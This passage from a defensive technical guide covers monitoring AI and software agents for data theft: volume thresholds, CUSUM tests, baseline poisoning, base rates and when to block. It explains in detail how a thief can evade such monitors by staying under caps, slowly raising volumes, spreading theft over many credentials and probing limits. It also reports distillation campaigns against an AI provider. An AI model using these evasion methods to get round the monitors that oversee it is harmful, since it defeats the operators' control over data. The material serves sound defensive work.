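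A total cap works best where legitimate activity transfers very little. *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) develops one for data hidden in queries to DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Almost every organisation has to allow these queries, and a query for a name under an attacker's domain ends up at the attacker's server. A hijacked machine can therefore send data out by encoding it in the names it looks up.

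Checking queries one at a time can't work in this case. Paxson and colleagues point out that a machine could send one bit a day by looking up one of two ordinary names. They accept that they can't detect such a theft and instead limit how much information can leave unnoticed. They add up everything one machine could have sent to one domain, and an analyst investigates if the total exceeds a set amount, such as 4 kilobytes a day.

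The difficulty is measuring information instead of traffic. On a sample day at one US research laboratory, 1,186 domains received at least 4 kilobytes of names, far too many to investigate. Most such traffic carries little information, since machines look up the same names again and again. The researchers therefore compress the sequence of queries in several ways and take the smallest result. Because the original sequence can be recovered from that result, the compressed size never understates the information in the queries. They do the same for the timing and type of the queries, because an attacker could also hide data there.

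For organisations where the data showed which machine made each query, the limit of 4 kilobytes a day led to an average of one or two investigations a week. Across all 230 billion queries in the data sets, the method found 59 confirmed cases of hidden communication. A thief who stays under the limit can send about 1.5 megabytes a year, or 1,500 customer records of one kilobyte each.

A comparable limit would not work for the example agent's reads, because its job involves reading 530,000 rows a day. It could work for the destinations the agent sends data to. If an integration delivers customer records to one partner and sends almost nothing anywhere else, a very low daily limit for every other destination would rarely cause a false alarm.

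Paxson and colleagues exclude attackers who spread the data over many domains or machines from their main analysis. The total for each domain or machine can then stay under the limit however long the theft goes on.

### Theft spread over many accounts

Suppose the thief in the running example has the credentials of ten similar agents and takes 100 rows an hour through each, still 1,000 rows an hour in total. The CUSUM for each agent now takes 431 hours on average to raise an alarm, compared with 738 hours when there is no theft.

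Monitoring the ten agents' combined volume makes the theft easier to detect, but doesn't fully offset the effect of spreading it among them. The combined volume has an SD of about 6,300 rows if the agents' busy hours are independent, so the theft amounts to 0.16 SDs. A CUSUM set for a shift of that size takes about 130 hours to detect it, with the same false-alarm interval as before. If the thief spreads the same theft over 100 agents, the honest activity of so many agents hides it for about 350 hours, by which time the thief has taken 350,000 rows.

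Counting reads per table can work better for a table the agents seldom read, because their combined reads of it will vary much less than their combined reads of everything.

The largest published example comes from Anthropic, a company that sells access to AI models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy the abilities of its model Claude by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but Anthropic's terms forbade it here. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, although the accounts probably varied a great deal.

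Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. A limit on each account would therefore have slowed a campaign only if the reseller could not open accounts fast enough.

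Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods, sent identical traffic patterns and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looks harmless by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

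The company has since built tools to detect coordinated activity and tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes the campaigns had used most. It doesn't report how long the campaigns ran before it noticed them, how many similar ones it may have missed, or how many honest customers its detectors flag by mistake. The company's report shows that linking accounts can reveal this kind of theft, but it doesn't include enough information to estimate how reliably.

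An organisation that monitors its own agents is in a better position than an AI provider, because only the organisation issues credentials to those agents. Anyone can apply for an account with a provider, but a thief who wants ten of the organisation's credentials has to steal ten. This advantage shrinks if one vendor's integration holds the credentials for many customers. The thief who broke into Drift gained access to hundreds of companies at once, and each could see only its own part of the theft.

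### How patient recorded thieves have been

The publicly reported thefts of customer data from Salesforce include some cautious behaviour, but few clear examples of theft spread over weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a group Google tracks as UNC6040, whose members phone employees, pose as IT support and persuade them to connect a malicious program to their company's Salesforce account. The program is often a modified version of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for bulk exports. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), the group has operated since October 2024 and has used queries to take data in bulk.

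In one case, an attacker exported the data in small chunks and had taken about 10 per cent of it when the victim detected the theft and withdrew access. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't say what led to the detection, so this may not have been a success for volume monitoring. Exporting data in small chunks isn't necessarily slow, because a program can request thousands of them in quick succession. The hourly number of rows would then still be high, and the number of queries would be higher than with large chunks.

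In another case, the attacker first ran many small test queries and then rapidly increased the volume to copy entire tables. A threshold on rows per hour would probably have missed the tests but reacted to the copying.

*Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* (ElAhdan, McWhirt et al., 2025), a guide to defending against the same group, reports that the group typically steals data quickly. In June 2025 the attackers took business names and contact details from one of Google's own Salesforce systems in a short period before Google cut off their access.

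Some attackers check the system's limits before they start. Datadog Security Labs includes this step in its outline of such thefts and adds that the attackers often stay within the limits they find. The Cloudflare thief also looked up the limits, and Cloudflare believes this was to avoid detection. The thief may also have wanted to make sure that the export would not fail halfway, but was not cautious about its speed. Less than half a minute after the export finished, the thief tried to delete the job.

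The limits that an outsider can look up usually protect the service from overload, and they can be far above what a given agent normally reads. A thief who stays within them may still exceed a threshold based on the agent's own history. Looking up the limits can also be a warning sign, but only if the agent has never done so before, because some legitimate programs check their limits routinely.

ElAhdan and colleagues provide a sample rule for credentials that programs use. The rule raises an alarm when one credential makes at least 50 calls and receives at least 100 megabytes within an hour, though they tell readers to adjust both numbers. A credential that stays just below 100 megabytes an hour can receive almost 2.4 gigabytes a day without raising an alarm. Because the rule also requires 50 calls, it could miss a single bulk job like the one at Cloudflare if the job produces too few log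 entries.

Several of ElAhdan and colleagues' other rules skip accounts on a list of known integrations, because scheduled transfers cause most of the false alarms. This is sensible for detecting a person who suddenly exports a table, but those rules cannot detect a thief who uses a stolen integration credential. The researchers therefore also recommend recording the normal frequency and volume of each program credential's use.

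The published cases can't show how common slow exfiltration is, because they include only thefts that somebody noticed, and a thief who takes a little every hour is the most likely to go unnoticed. Even the fast thefts were hard to recognise. Microsoft followed a series of these campaigns from mid-2025 to mid-2026 and reports that the attackers' activity often looked no different from that of a legitimate integration, and that sign-in records showed nothing unusual. In June 2026 an attacker who had broken into Klue, a market intelligence service, used its credentials to take data from customers' Salesforce systems in the same way.

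Signs other than volume may expose a slow thief sooner. According to ElAhdan and colleagues, legitimate integrations nearly always connect from a small, stable set of network addresses, so a credential used from a different network is a strong sign of theft. Microsoft's detections flag connected programs that use a new address or read a type of record they have not read before. In the running example, the CUSUM takes 29 hours to detect the missing rows, while a thief who connects from an unfamiliar address could trigger an alarm with the first query.

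## Theft that changes what counts as normal

The calculations in the previous section kept the example agent's baseline at 10,000 rows an hour. Most systems that learn a baseline also keep updating it, because legitimate volumes change. If a thief is reading data with the agent's credential, each update counts the stolen rows as normal behaviour and raises the next threshold. Security researchers call this poisoning. The thief can do this with ordinary reads, without access to the system that computes the threshold.

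### Twice normal with a refreshed average

A limit set as a multiple of normal volume stays fixed only while the average does. Suppose the limit is twice the previous week's average, which starts at 10,000 rows an hour, and a thief raises the total volume by half each week. In the first week the volume averages 15,000 rows an hour, against a limit of 20,000. In the second it averages 22,500, but the limit is now 30,000. The volume always averages three quarters of the limit, and by the eighth week it is about 26 times (1.5^8) the original average.

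The rule fires about once in the first week, when the limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the new average, and almost never after that. A thief who starts with a smaller rise can avoid even that alarm. Over the eight weeks, the thief takes about 106 million rows, counting only ordinary hours. If the limit had stayed at 20,000, a thief could have taken at most about 12.9 million rows on top of the agent's own work.

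Lowering the multiple slows this growth but doesn't stop it. A rule with a multiple of m limits only the ratio between one week's volume and the next, so a thief who multiplies the volume by less than m each week can continue indefinitely.

### A 3-SD threshold that follows the thief

A statistical threshold is harder for a thief to raise, because it depends on the spread as well as the average. Suppose the system relearns both every week, and the thief takes a constant amount within each week, so that the SD stays at 2,000 rows. If the thief increases that amount by one SD each week, the threshold stays only two SDs above the current average, and the agent causes 3.7 alarms a week instead of 0.2.

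| Weekly rise, in rows an hour | Alarms a week | Extra rows an hour after 26 weeks | Rows taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | – | – |
| 200 | 0.3 | 5,200 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 26,000 | 57 million |
| 2,000 | 3.7 | 52,000 | 113 million |

Whether the faster thefts succeed depends on what happens after an alarm. Several alarms a week will probably lead to a proper investigation if each one stops the agent until someone finds the cause, but the theft will continue if an analyst closes alerts for hours only slightly above the threshold. Counting each agent's alarms would expose a weekly rise of 2,000 rows, but a rise of 200 causes only eight alarms in half a year, compared with six from honest work. A cumulative sum test against the same refreshed average needs about 264 hours to detect 200 extra rows, and the average changes before then.

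The number of alarms also depends on the spread. If the agent's standard deviation were 4,000 rows, the thief could add 4,000 rows an hour every week and still cause only 3.7 alarms.

### How fast a baseline forgets

Early intrusion detectors gradually reduced the weight of old data. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a system that SRI built on Denning's model. Every day the system multiplied the weight of its old data by 0.9862, giving it a half-life of 50 days. It kept separate profiles for working and non-working days and aged each one only on its own kind of day. A weekend profile therefore took 50 weekend days, or nearly half a year, to lose half its weight. For the successor system, *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) recommended a half-life of 30 days, which the security officer could change.

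Lunt's team recognised that an insider who knew about the comparison could defeat it by slowly changing their behaviour until the system had learned a new pattern, then carrying out the attack within that pattern.

In the running example, suppose the system calculates its average and SD from past data weighted with a 30-day half-life, and the thief increases the hourly theft by 55 rows each day. The learned average eventually lags the true one by about 2,400 rows. But the learned SD also grows, from 2,000 rows to about 3,100, because the record contains both old, low volumes and recent, high ones. Alarms peak at one a week about six weeks in, then become rarer. From about the sixteenth week, they are less frequent than before the theft.

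Over the first year the agent causes about 12 alarms, compared with 11 without a thief. By then its ordinary hourly volume has tripled, and the thief has taken about 84 million rows, as many as the agent read for its own work. If the SD were measured within each day, the SD would stay at 2,000 rows and the same theft would eventually cause about six alarms a week, though a more patient thief could still avoid detection.

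Forgetting old data more slowly limits how fast a thief can raise the volume, but it also blocks more legitimate downloads when an agent's workload grows. Suppose the company takes on a large customer and the agent's average jumps permanently from 10,000 to 15,000 rows an hour. The old threshold of 16,000 is now only half an SD above the average, so it causes about seven false alarms a day at first. The table shows how long these take to fall to one a week, and how quickly a thief can raise the volume without causing more than about one alarm a week during the first year.

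| Data the system learns from | Days until honest growth causes no more than one alarm a week | Daily rise open to a thief, in rows an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The previous week only | 7 | 143 |
| All data, with a 30-day half-life | 12 | 55 |
| All data, with a 50-day half-life | 20 | 33 |
| All data, equally weighted, starting with one year | 117 | 4 |

No setting does well in both columns. The last setting limits the thief to 4 rows a day, but it causes four months of false alarms, so the agent's owner would probably switch the rule off.

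### Experiments on a backbone network

The best-known experiments on gradual poisoning used traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main connection points. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector based on principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns (here four) that explain most of the variation in traffic across a network's links. The detector raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit these patterns. Each week of data contained 2,016 measurements for each of 54 links.

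The simulated attacker wanted to overload a victim's machine by sending a flood of traffic through the network unnoticed. During the week before, the attacker added junk traffic along the route of the planned flood. In one version the amounts were random. In another the attacker added more junk when traffic was already high, which widened the variation and distorted the learned patterns more effectively.

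Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of the floods. Adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the affected links doubled that figure, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. The researchers also tested a slower attack, called Boiling Frog, in which the junk traffic grew each week. When it grew by 5 per cent a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting a flood past the detector.

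A thief can also widen the variation in a single agent's downloads. If the thief takes nothing in half the hours and 4,000 rows an hour in the other half, the SD rises to about 2,800 rows and the next week's threshold to about 20,500. Stealing the same total at a steady 2,000 rows an hour would raise the threshold only to 18,000. But the uneven theft causes about 13 alarms in its first week, because the row counts in the high hours come much closer to the old threshold.

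*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined these attacks in more detail and proposed a defence that replaced the variance in the pattern search with the median absolute deviation and set the alarm threshold using a distribution with longer tails than the bell curve. With moderate amounts of junk traffic, the original detector did little better than chance, while the new one remained far more accurate. Without poisoning, the new detector performed about as well as the original.

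Robust statistics help less against the thief in the running example, because 1,000 extra rows in every hour raise the median by 1,000, just as they raise the average. The thief can also wait much longer than the attacker on Abilene, because the thief gets data in every poisoned hour, whereas the junk traffic on Abilene only prepared for the flood.

### How far an attacker can move the average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how far poisoning can shift a learned average under different update rules. Their detector represents each event as a point and computes the average of past points. It accepts any new point within a fixed distance (the radius) of that average, then includes the new point in the average. They assume the attacker knows the detector's state at all times. The attacker's best move is to place each point at the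 edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack.

If the detector starts with n points and keeps all its data, i attack points can shift the average by at most

shift = ln(1 + i / n)

measured in radii. If it always keeps the weight of n points and replaces old data with new, the shift is

shift = i / n

For the example agent, the radius is the 6,000 rows between the average and the 3-SD threshold, and n is 322, the number of ordinary hours in fourteen days. Suppose the thief can see the agent's own volume and always tops it up to the threshold. If the system keeps only a fixed amount of data, the thief needs 966 ordinary hours, or 42 days, to raise the average by three radii, from 10,000 to 28,000 rows. If the system keeps everything, the same shift takes at least 267 days.

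Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies every new point. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, honest points keep pulling the average back. An attack point pulls it forward by one radius' worth, while an honest point pulls it back in proportion to the shift so far. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν) × shift, so the expected shift never exceeds

maximum shift = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the points can move the average by about 0.05 radii, and one who supplies 20 per cent can move it by 0.25 radii, however long the attack lasts.

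Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 real requests to a web server and 20 kinds of attack. When the attacker controlled all the new data and the detector held 250 points, the attacker never had to replace more than 35 per cent of those points for an attack to pass as normal. When the attacker controlled only part of the new data, they calculated that the share needed was between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one of the hardest attacks, for which the calculated minimum was 15.2 per cent, the attacker failed with 14 per cent of the new data and succeeded with 16 per cent.

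This protection fails when a thief uses an agent's credential around the clock. In the web test, honest requests were separate points that the attacker couldn't change. The example agent, however, has only one total per hour, which adds honest and stolen rows together. A thief who reads in every hour affects every point, so ν is effectively 1 and the average has no upper bound. The bound applies again only if the baseline includes data that the thief can't influence.

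They also suggest monitoring the detector's false alarms. As the average moves towards the attack, legitimate points on the far side fall outside the accepted region. If the false alarm rate exceeds a set limit, 0.5 per cent in their tests, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. A volume rule with only an upper threshold would never raise these false alarms, because hours without theft would just look low. If the rule also had a lower threshold, the agent's legitimate activity could trigger an alarm on a night when the thief takes nothing.

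### Leaving flagged data out

The simplest defence is to exclude from the baseline any hour that caused an alarm. This prevents a single huge export from raising the threshold, but has little effect on a gradual theft, most of which never causes an alarm. The weekly retraining in *ANTIDOTE* removed detected anomalies, and the poisoning still worked.

Exclusion can also make a threshold too strict. Removing the busiest honest hours lowers the average and the SD, which lowers the threshold, so the system flags more hours. The effect is negligible if volumes follow a bell curve, but if they follow an exponential distribution, repeated exclusion raises false alarms from 1.8 to about 5.3 per cent of hours. After a large honest rise in volume, the baseline may hardly adapt, because the system excludes nearly all the hours at the new level.

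IDES, by contrast, added flagged behaviour to the profile like any other because, as Lunt's team explained, an alarm doesn't prove an intrusion. If an administrator later confirmed an intrusion, the system could restore the previous profile. Lunt's team expected that decision within about a day. If a theft has lasted two months, going back one day removes almost none of the poisoned data, so the system would need to keep much older copies.

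### Frozen references and growth ceilings

A frozen reference is a baseline from a period that somebody has checked, kept alongside the moving baseline. The moving baseline can still catch sudden jumps, while the frozen one shows how far normal behaviour has drifted in total. In 1988, Lunt and colleagues were developing a related measure of how quickly a user's normal behaviour was changing and whether its range was widening.

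For the example agent, the system could raise an alarm when the weekly average exceeds the frozen average by 25 per cent, or 2,500 rows an hour. An average over 161 ordinary hours has an SD of about 158 rows if the hours are independent, so chance would practically never cause this alarm. The thief who increases the hourly theft by 55 rows each day would trigger it after about seven weeks, having taken about 1.5 million rows. Without the frozen average for comparison, the same thief took 84 million rows in a year.

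A thief who takes less can stay below the threshold indefinitely. Taking 2,000 extra rows an hour yields 322,000 a week and triggers no alarm unless legitimate use grows enough to fill the remaining margin. A frozen baseline can also be wrong from the start if the thief was already active when it was set.

A variation is to cap how fast the threshold may rise. If the twice-normal limit can grow by no more than 5 per cent a month, it can reach only about 21,900 rows after eight weeks, whatever the thief does. The thief who raised the volume by half each week would exceed it in the second week. But the cap still lets the threshold rise by 80 per cent in a year, and if the agent's legitimate work doesn't grow, the thief can use the whole increase. The cap also delays adjustment to legitimate jumps in volume. After the large new customer arrives, the 3-SD threshold needs to rise from 16,000 to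 21,000 rows, which takes more than five months at that pace unless somebody overrides the cap.

### Peers and a person's approval

Comparing an agent with its peers, as IDES already did, adds data that a thief can't influence. If one of ten similar agents supplies poisoned data to a shared baseline, ν is 10 per cent and the thief can move the average by at most 0.11 radii.

Comparing an agent with its peers can also help distinguish theft from growth. If a company gains customers, all the agents that serve them should become busier, while a thief with one credential makes one agent's activity drift away from the rest. This works only if the agents share the same causes of growth, because a large customer assigned to a single agent looks the same as a theft. A thief with every agent's credentials can also avoid detection by raising their activity together.

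The peer threshold calculated earlier for a new agent is about 16,200 rows above the group's average, because it has to allow for differences between agents. A thief using an agent that normally reads the average amount could take well over 10,000 extra rows an hour without regularly exceeding it. Tracking how each agent's volume changes relative to its peers is more sensitive than comparing the volumes themselves.

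Somebody may have to decide whether a new level of activity is legitimate. The NIDES report listed the ability to update profiles without human intervention among its criteria for judging a statistical method, and manual approval becomes a burden with many agents. If 1,000 agents each increase their activity by 5 per cent a month and need approval whenever it is 25 per cent above their frozen reference, staff must make about seven decisions a day. Doubling the margin to 50 per cent reduces this to about four, but lets a thief take twice as much without review.

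Volume alone can't separate growth from theft, so the reviewer also needs data to compare with the agent's task, such as the rows read per customer or a list of the tables that account for the rise. If the reviewer approves the rise without this comparison, any stolen volume becomes part of the new frozen reference, and the thief can start increasing the volume again from that higher level.

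## When to block, and how to combine the rules

A threshold accurate enough for alerts can be too inaccurate for blocking. Suppose an organisation runs 500 agents and checks each one every hour against a threshold 3 SDs above its average. If volumes follow a bell curve, legitimate work exceeds the threshold in 0.135 per cent of hours, or about 16 times a day in total. A small security team can read 16 alerts a day. But if the system blocks the agent each time, it interrupts about 16 legitimate tasks a day, and somebody has to check and restart each one.

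Almost none of these blocks would stop a thief. The 500 agents work a total of 1,080,000 hours in 90 days, and about 1,460 of those hours exceed the threshold by chance. If a thief takes a large amount of data in just one hour, the organisation makes about 1,460 false blocks and one true one. These figures and the sums of money below are illustrative, because nobody has published the rate of theft through software agents.

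### Base rates

The share of hours that contain a theft is called the base rate. Bayes' theorem shows how it affects the probability that a given alarm is real:

probability of theft = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the base rate, s is the chance that a theft exceeds the threshold, and f is the chance that an honest hour does. With r at 1 in 1,080,000, s at 1 and f at 0.135 per cent, the result is 0.07 per cent. More than 99.9 per cent of alarms are therefore false, even though the threshold catches every theft and correctly passes about 99.9 per cent of honest hours. People tend to overlook this because they judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

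Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to a small site with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that its computers produced a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector could raise a false alarm on only about one record in 100,000, even if it caught every intrusion. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought that nobody would bother to respond.

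Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and wanted future work to measure them. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly. Two intrusions a day is a high rate for such a small site, and at a lower rate, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

### The cost rule

Whether to block depends on the costs as well as the probability. Let p be the probability that an alarm is a theft, C the cost of a false block and L the loss that a block prevents if there is a thief. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and letting the agent continue has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking is cheaper when

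p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

This is a case of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities, the general principle set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

Suppose a block would prevent a loss of $500,000. If a false block costs $200, blocking pays when p is above 0.04 per cent. The 3-SD threshold meets this requirement, with a p of 0.07 per cent. If a false block costs $2,000, p must be above 0.4 per cent, and the same threshold is not accurate enough. Over the 90 days, false blocks would cost about $292,000 in the first case and $2.9 million in the second, to prevent one loss of $500,000.

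The break-even cost is L divided by the number of false blocks per true block, or about $343 here. The next table shows how this cost changes with the threshold, assuming the theft is large enough to exceed all three.

| Threshold | False blocks in 90 days, bell curve | Break-even cost of a false block | False blocks in 90 days, exponential distribution | Break-even cost of a false block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
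| 3 SDs | 1,458 | $343 | 19,781 | $25 |
| 4 SDs | 34 | $14,600 | 7,277 | $69 |
| 5 SDs | 0.3 | $1.6 million | 2,677 | $187 |

For agents whose volumes follow a bell curve, raising the threshold from 3 to 5 standard deviations makes blocking worthwhile at almost any plausible cost per false block. For agents with long-tailed volumes, blocking at 5 standard deviations is still worthwhile only if a false block costs less than $187. An organisation that doesn't know which distribution its agents follow therefore can't tell whether blocking is worthwhile.

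By the same cost rule, an alert can be worthwhile where a block isn't. If an analyst spends $20 worth of time on each alarm, 1,458 alarms cost about $29,000. Even if the analyst responds late and saves only half of the $500,000, the alerts save several times what they cost.

### Estimating C and L

*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, by Lee, Fan and colleagues, aims to achieve an organisation's security goals at the lowest cost. Its section *Cost Factors and Metrics* distinguishes the damage an attack does if nothing stops it, the cost of responding to an alarm and the cost of running the detector.

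L includes only the damage that a block can still prevent. If a thief finishes an export in three minutes and the system checks volumes at the end of the hour, L is close to zero for that data, although a block may prevent a second export. For a slow theft, L is mostly the data the thief would take in later weeks, so it is largest at the beginning.

C, the cost of a false block, differs greatly between agents. Stopping an agent that drafts internal summaries may only delay somebody by a few minutes, while stopping one that processes orders may lose sales. The same alarm can therefore justify a block for one agent and only an alert for another. The organisation can also lower C by having workflows that depend on an agent switch to a safe fallback when it becomes unavailable, as AWS recommends. If this reduces C from $2,000 to $200, blocking becomes worthwhile in the example without any change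 to the statistics. AWS also suggests requiring several people to approve an agent's return to service. This prevents anyone from restoring a compromised agent too soon, but it makes each false block last longer.

The base rate of theft is the hardest number to estimate, because an organisation knows only about the thefts it has noticed. With ten thefts in 90 days instead of one, the break-even cost rises from $343 to about $3,430. It is safer to calculate the break-even cost at several plausible rates and block automatically only where blocking is worthwhile even at the lowest rate.

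Another option is to wait for more evidence before blocking. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. A simple version for the 500 agents would block an agent only after two consecutive hours above 3 SDs. If hours were independent, this would happen by chance about twice in 90 days, compared with 1,460 times for a single hour above 3 SDs. The true number would be higher because busy hours tend to follow one another. Waiting also lets a thief keep everything taken in the first two hours.

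How far the volume exceeds the threshold is also evidence. If the example agent's hourly volumes follow a bell curve, 83 per cent of its false alarms come from hours with between 16,000 and 17,000 rows. An hour with 150,000 rows would almost never occur by chance, so it makes little sense to respond to both alarms in the same way.

### Alert budgets

An alert budget is the number of false alarms a day that the people reviewing them can handle. It determines how often each test may misfire:

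false-alarm rate per test = alert budget / (number of agents × tests per agent per day)

With 500 agents, hourly tests and a budget of one false alarm a day across all agents, the false-alarm rate per test is 1 in 12,000. If volumes follow a bell curve, the threshold is about 3.8 SDs above the average, or roughly 17,500 rows for the example agent. With 5,000 agents, it rises to about 4.3 SDs, or 18,600 rows. For an agent with exponentially distributed volumes and an average of 10,000 rows, the same increase in agents raises the threshold by about 23,000 rows. Adding agents therefore loosens the limit on each existing agent, even if its own behaviour hasn't changed.

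Canale found a similar effect in the simulated company described earlier. With ten times as many people and ten times the traffic, one combined detection system caught 32 per cent of attacks at a limit of ten false alarms a day, down from 62 per cent.

Baselines find far fewer attacks when the budget for false alarms is small. Canale's behaviour baselines, which flag unusual volumes and actions new to the account, found 56 per cent of the attacks but caused 317 false alarms a day. Within a budget of ten false alarms a day, they found only 7 per cent. On CERT's data set of insider attacks, which is also synthetic, similar baselines found 89 per cent of the attacks but caused 291 false alarms a day.

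Combining the baselines with other signals worked much better within the budget. Each signal in Canale's system has a score, s, and a weight, w, that is lower if the rule behind it fires often:

w = s / (1 + f / 10)

where f is the number of times the rule fires in a day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. The system then adds the signal to the account's risk, R:

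new R = 1 − (1 − R) × (1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each raise the risk from zero to 0.75, which is enough for an alert. With this method, the system found 49 per cent of the attacks with at most ten false alarms a day, and 63 per cent when the rules had exceptions for known harmless activity. On the CERT data, combining signals found only 46 to 47 per cent of the attacks, about half as many as the baselines found alone, but reduced false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day.

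An account's risk halves every six hours, so a signal from the same time yesterday has only a sixteenth of its original effect. This method would therefore not add up the small excesses of a slow theft. A longer half-life would preserve more of each signal, but when Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

These results come from simulated data. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where only one kind of log was available, the systems detected the activity of a team of test attackers only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

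### False alarms in practice

Salesforce's monitoring of AI agents, described earlier, reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. An hourly 3-SD rule applied to Salesforce's 12,000 active agents would cause about 390 false alarms a day if the hourly values followed a bell curve. But the ratio of prompts to alerts doesn't measure accuracy. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the speakers recommended adjusting the detection rules until they produce a target number of alerts, so a low number partly reflects the target. The summary doesn't report how many of the alerts were real or how many attacks the system missed, and the team was still working on a way to record whether each alert was correct.

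Salesforce hadn't yet allowed the system to block agents automatically. It scored sessions in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours, which is too slow to stop most thefts. Salesforce planned to score sessions while they ran and to immediately end a session or withdraw its credential if its behaviour was so unusual that it was almost certainly not due to chance. Before customers get this feature, the system must pass an exercise in which Salesforce's own testers attack it.

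Snowflake, a data platform company, uses a detector that looks for misuse in the sequence of an agent's actions. It published the results of a review in which people individually checked 610 flagged sessions from the company's internal use. The reviewers confirmed 21 as real detections and 561 as authorised work. Two more were possible detections, and 26 needed more information. Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks.

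Snowflake's review, carried out before the detector was allowed to intervene in live sessions, shows how few alarms may be real even when the system examines what the agent did. If 21 of 610 is typical, p is 3.4 per cent, and blocking is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents is more than 28 times the harm a false block causes. The review did not test volume thresholds, and it covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how much misuse the detector missed.

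Canale tested automatic blocking based on a language model's verdicts rather than on volume. The automatic system contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes, and people had to review 6 alerts a day. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Two of the automatic system's 16 daily actions stopped legitimate work, but the simulated company suffered dozens of attacks a day. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the number of false blocks stayed the same, the system would make about 14 false blocks for each true one.

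### How often organisations block

*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a survey of 418 IT and security professionals conducted in January 2026, suggests that few organisations block agents automatically. When an AI agent exceeds its scope, 11 per cent said they block the action automatically, 38 per cent require a person's approval and 24 per cent log it. In 53 per cent of organisations, agents work autonomously on low-risk tasks while people review riskier actions. Fifty-nine per cent monitor their agents only periodically, which can't stop a theft that takes minutes.

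Exceeding a scope covers more than exceeding a volume limit. The figures don't show why so few organisations block, but they may fear false blocks or lack the means to block. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The figures for data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation, are similarly low. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), only 16 per cent of respondents who had experienced data loss said the software blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, citing the same survey, reports that organisations caught just over a third of incidents after the data had gone. Jazz, a DLP vendor, sponsored the survey, which covered 433 IT and security professionals. *DLP in the AI Era* lists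 false positives and pressure from the business among the reasons enforcement is limited. The 16 per cent may understate how often blocking works, since an organisation that stopped every leak might not report any data loss.

### A combined rule

An organisation can combine several rules and give those with more false alarms less disruptive responses. A limit that legitimate work almost never reaches can block the download or query. A threshold that legitimate work crosses every month should have a milder consequence, such as a delay or a request for approval. A test for gradual data theft can alert a person, because legitimate growth in use will also trigger it.

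For the example agent, the combined rule has four parts: a cap of 20,000 rows an hour, a threshold of 16,000 rows an hour, a cumulative sum test and an allowance for the nightly job. The job has its own credential, so the main credential reads about 10,000 rows every hour, including the hour from 02:00. The average and SD come from a frozen reference that a person has checked.

Before each read of n rows:

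1. If the request uses the job's credential, check that the job started between 01:00 and 05:00, that it hasn't already run that night, and that this run's total, including n, is no more than 335,000 rows. If so, allow the read. Otherwise, hold the request and ask the job's owner. Skip the remaining steps for the job.
2. For the main credential, add n to the rows already read in the current clock hour. If the total exceeds 20,000, refuse the read, suspend the credential and notify a person.
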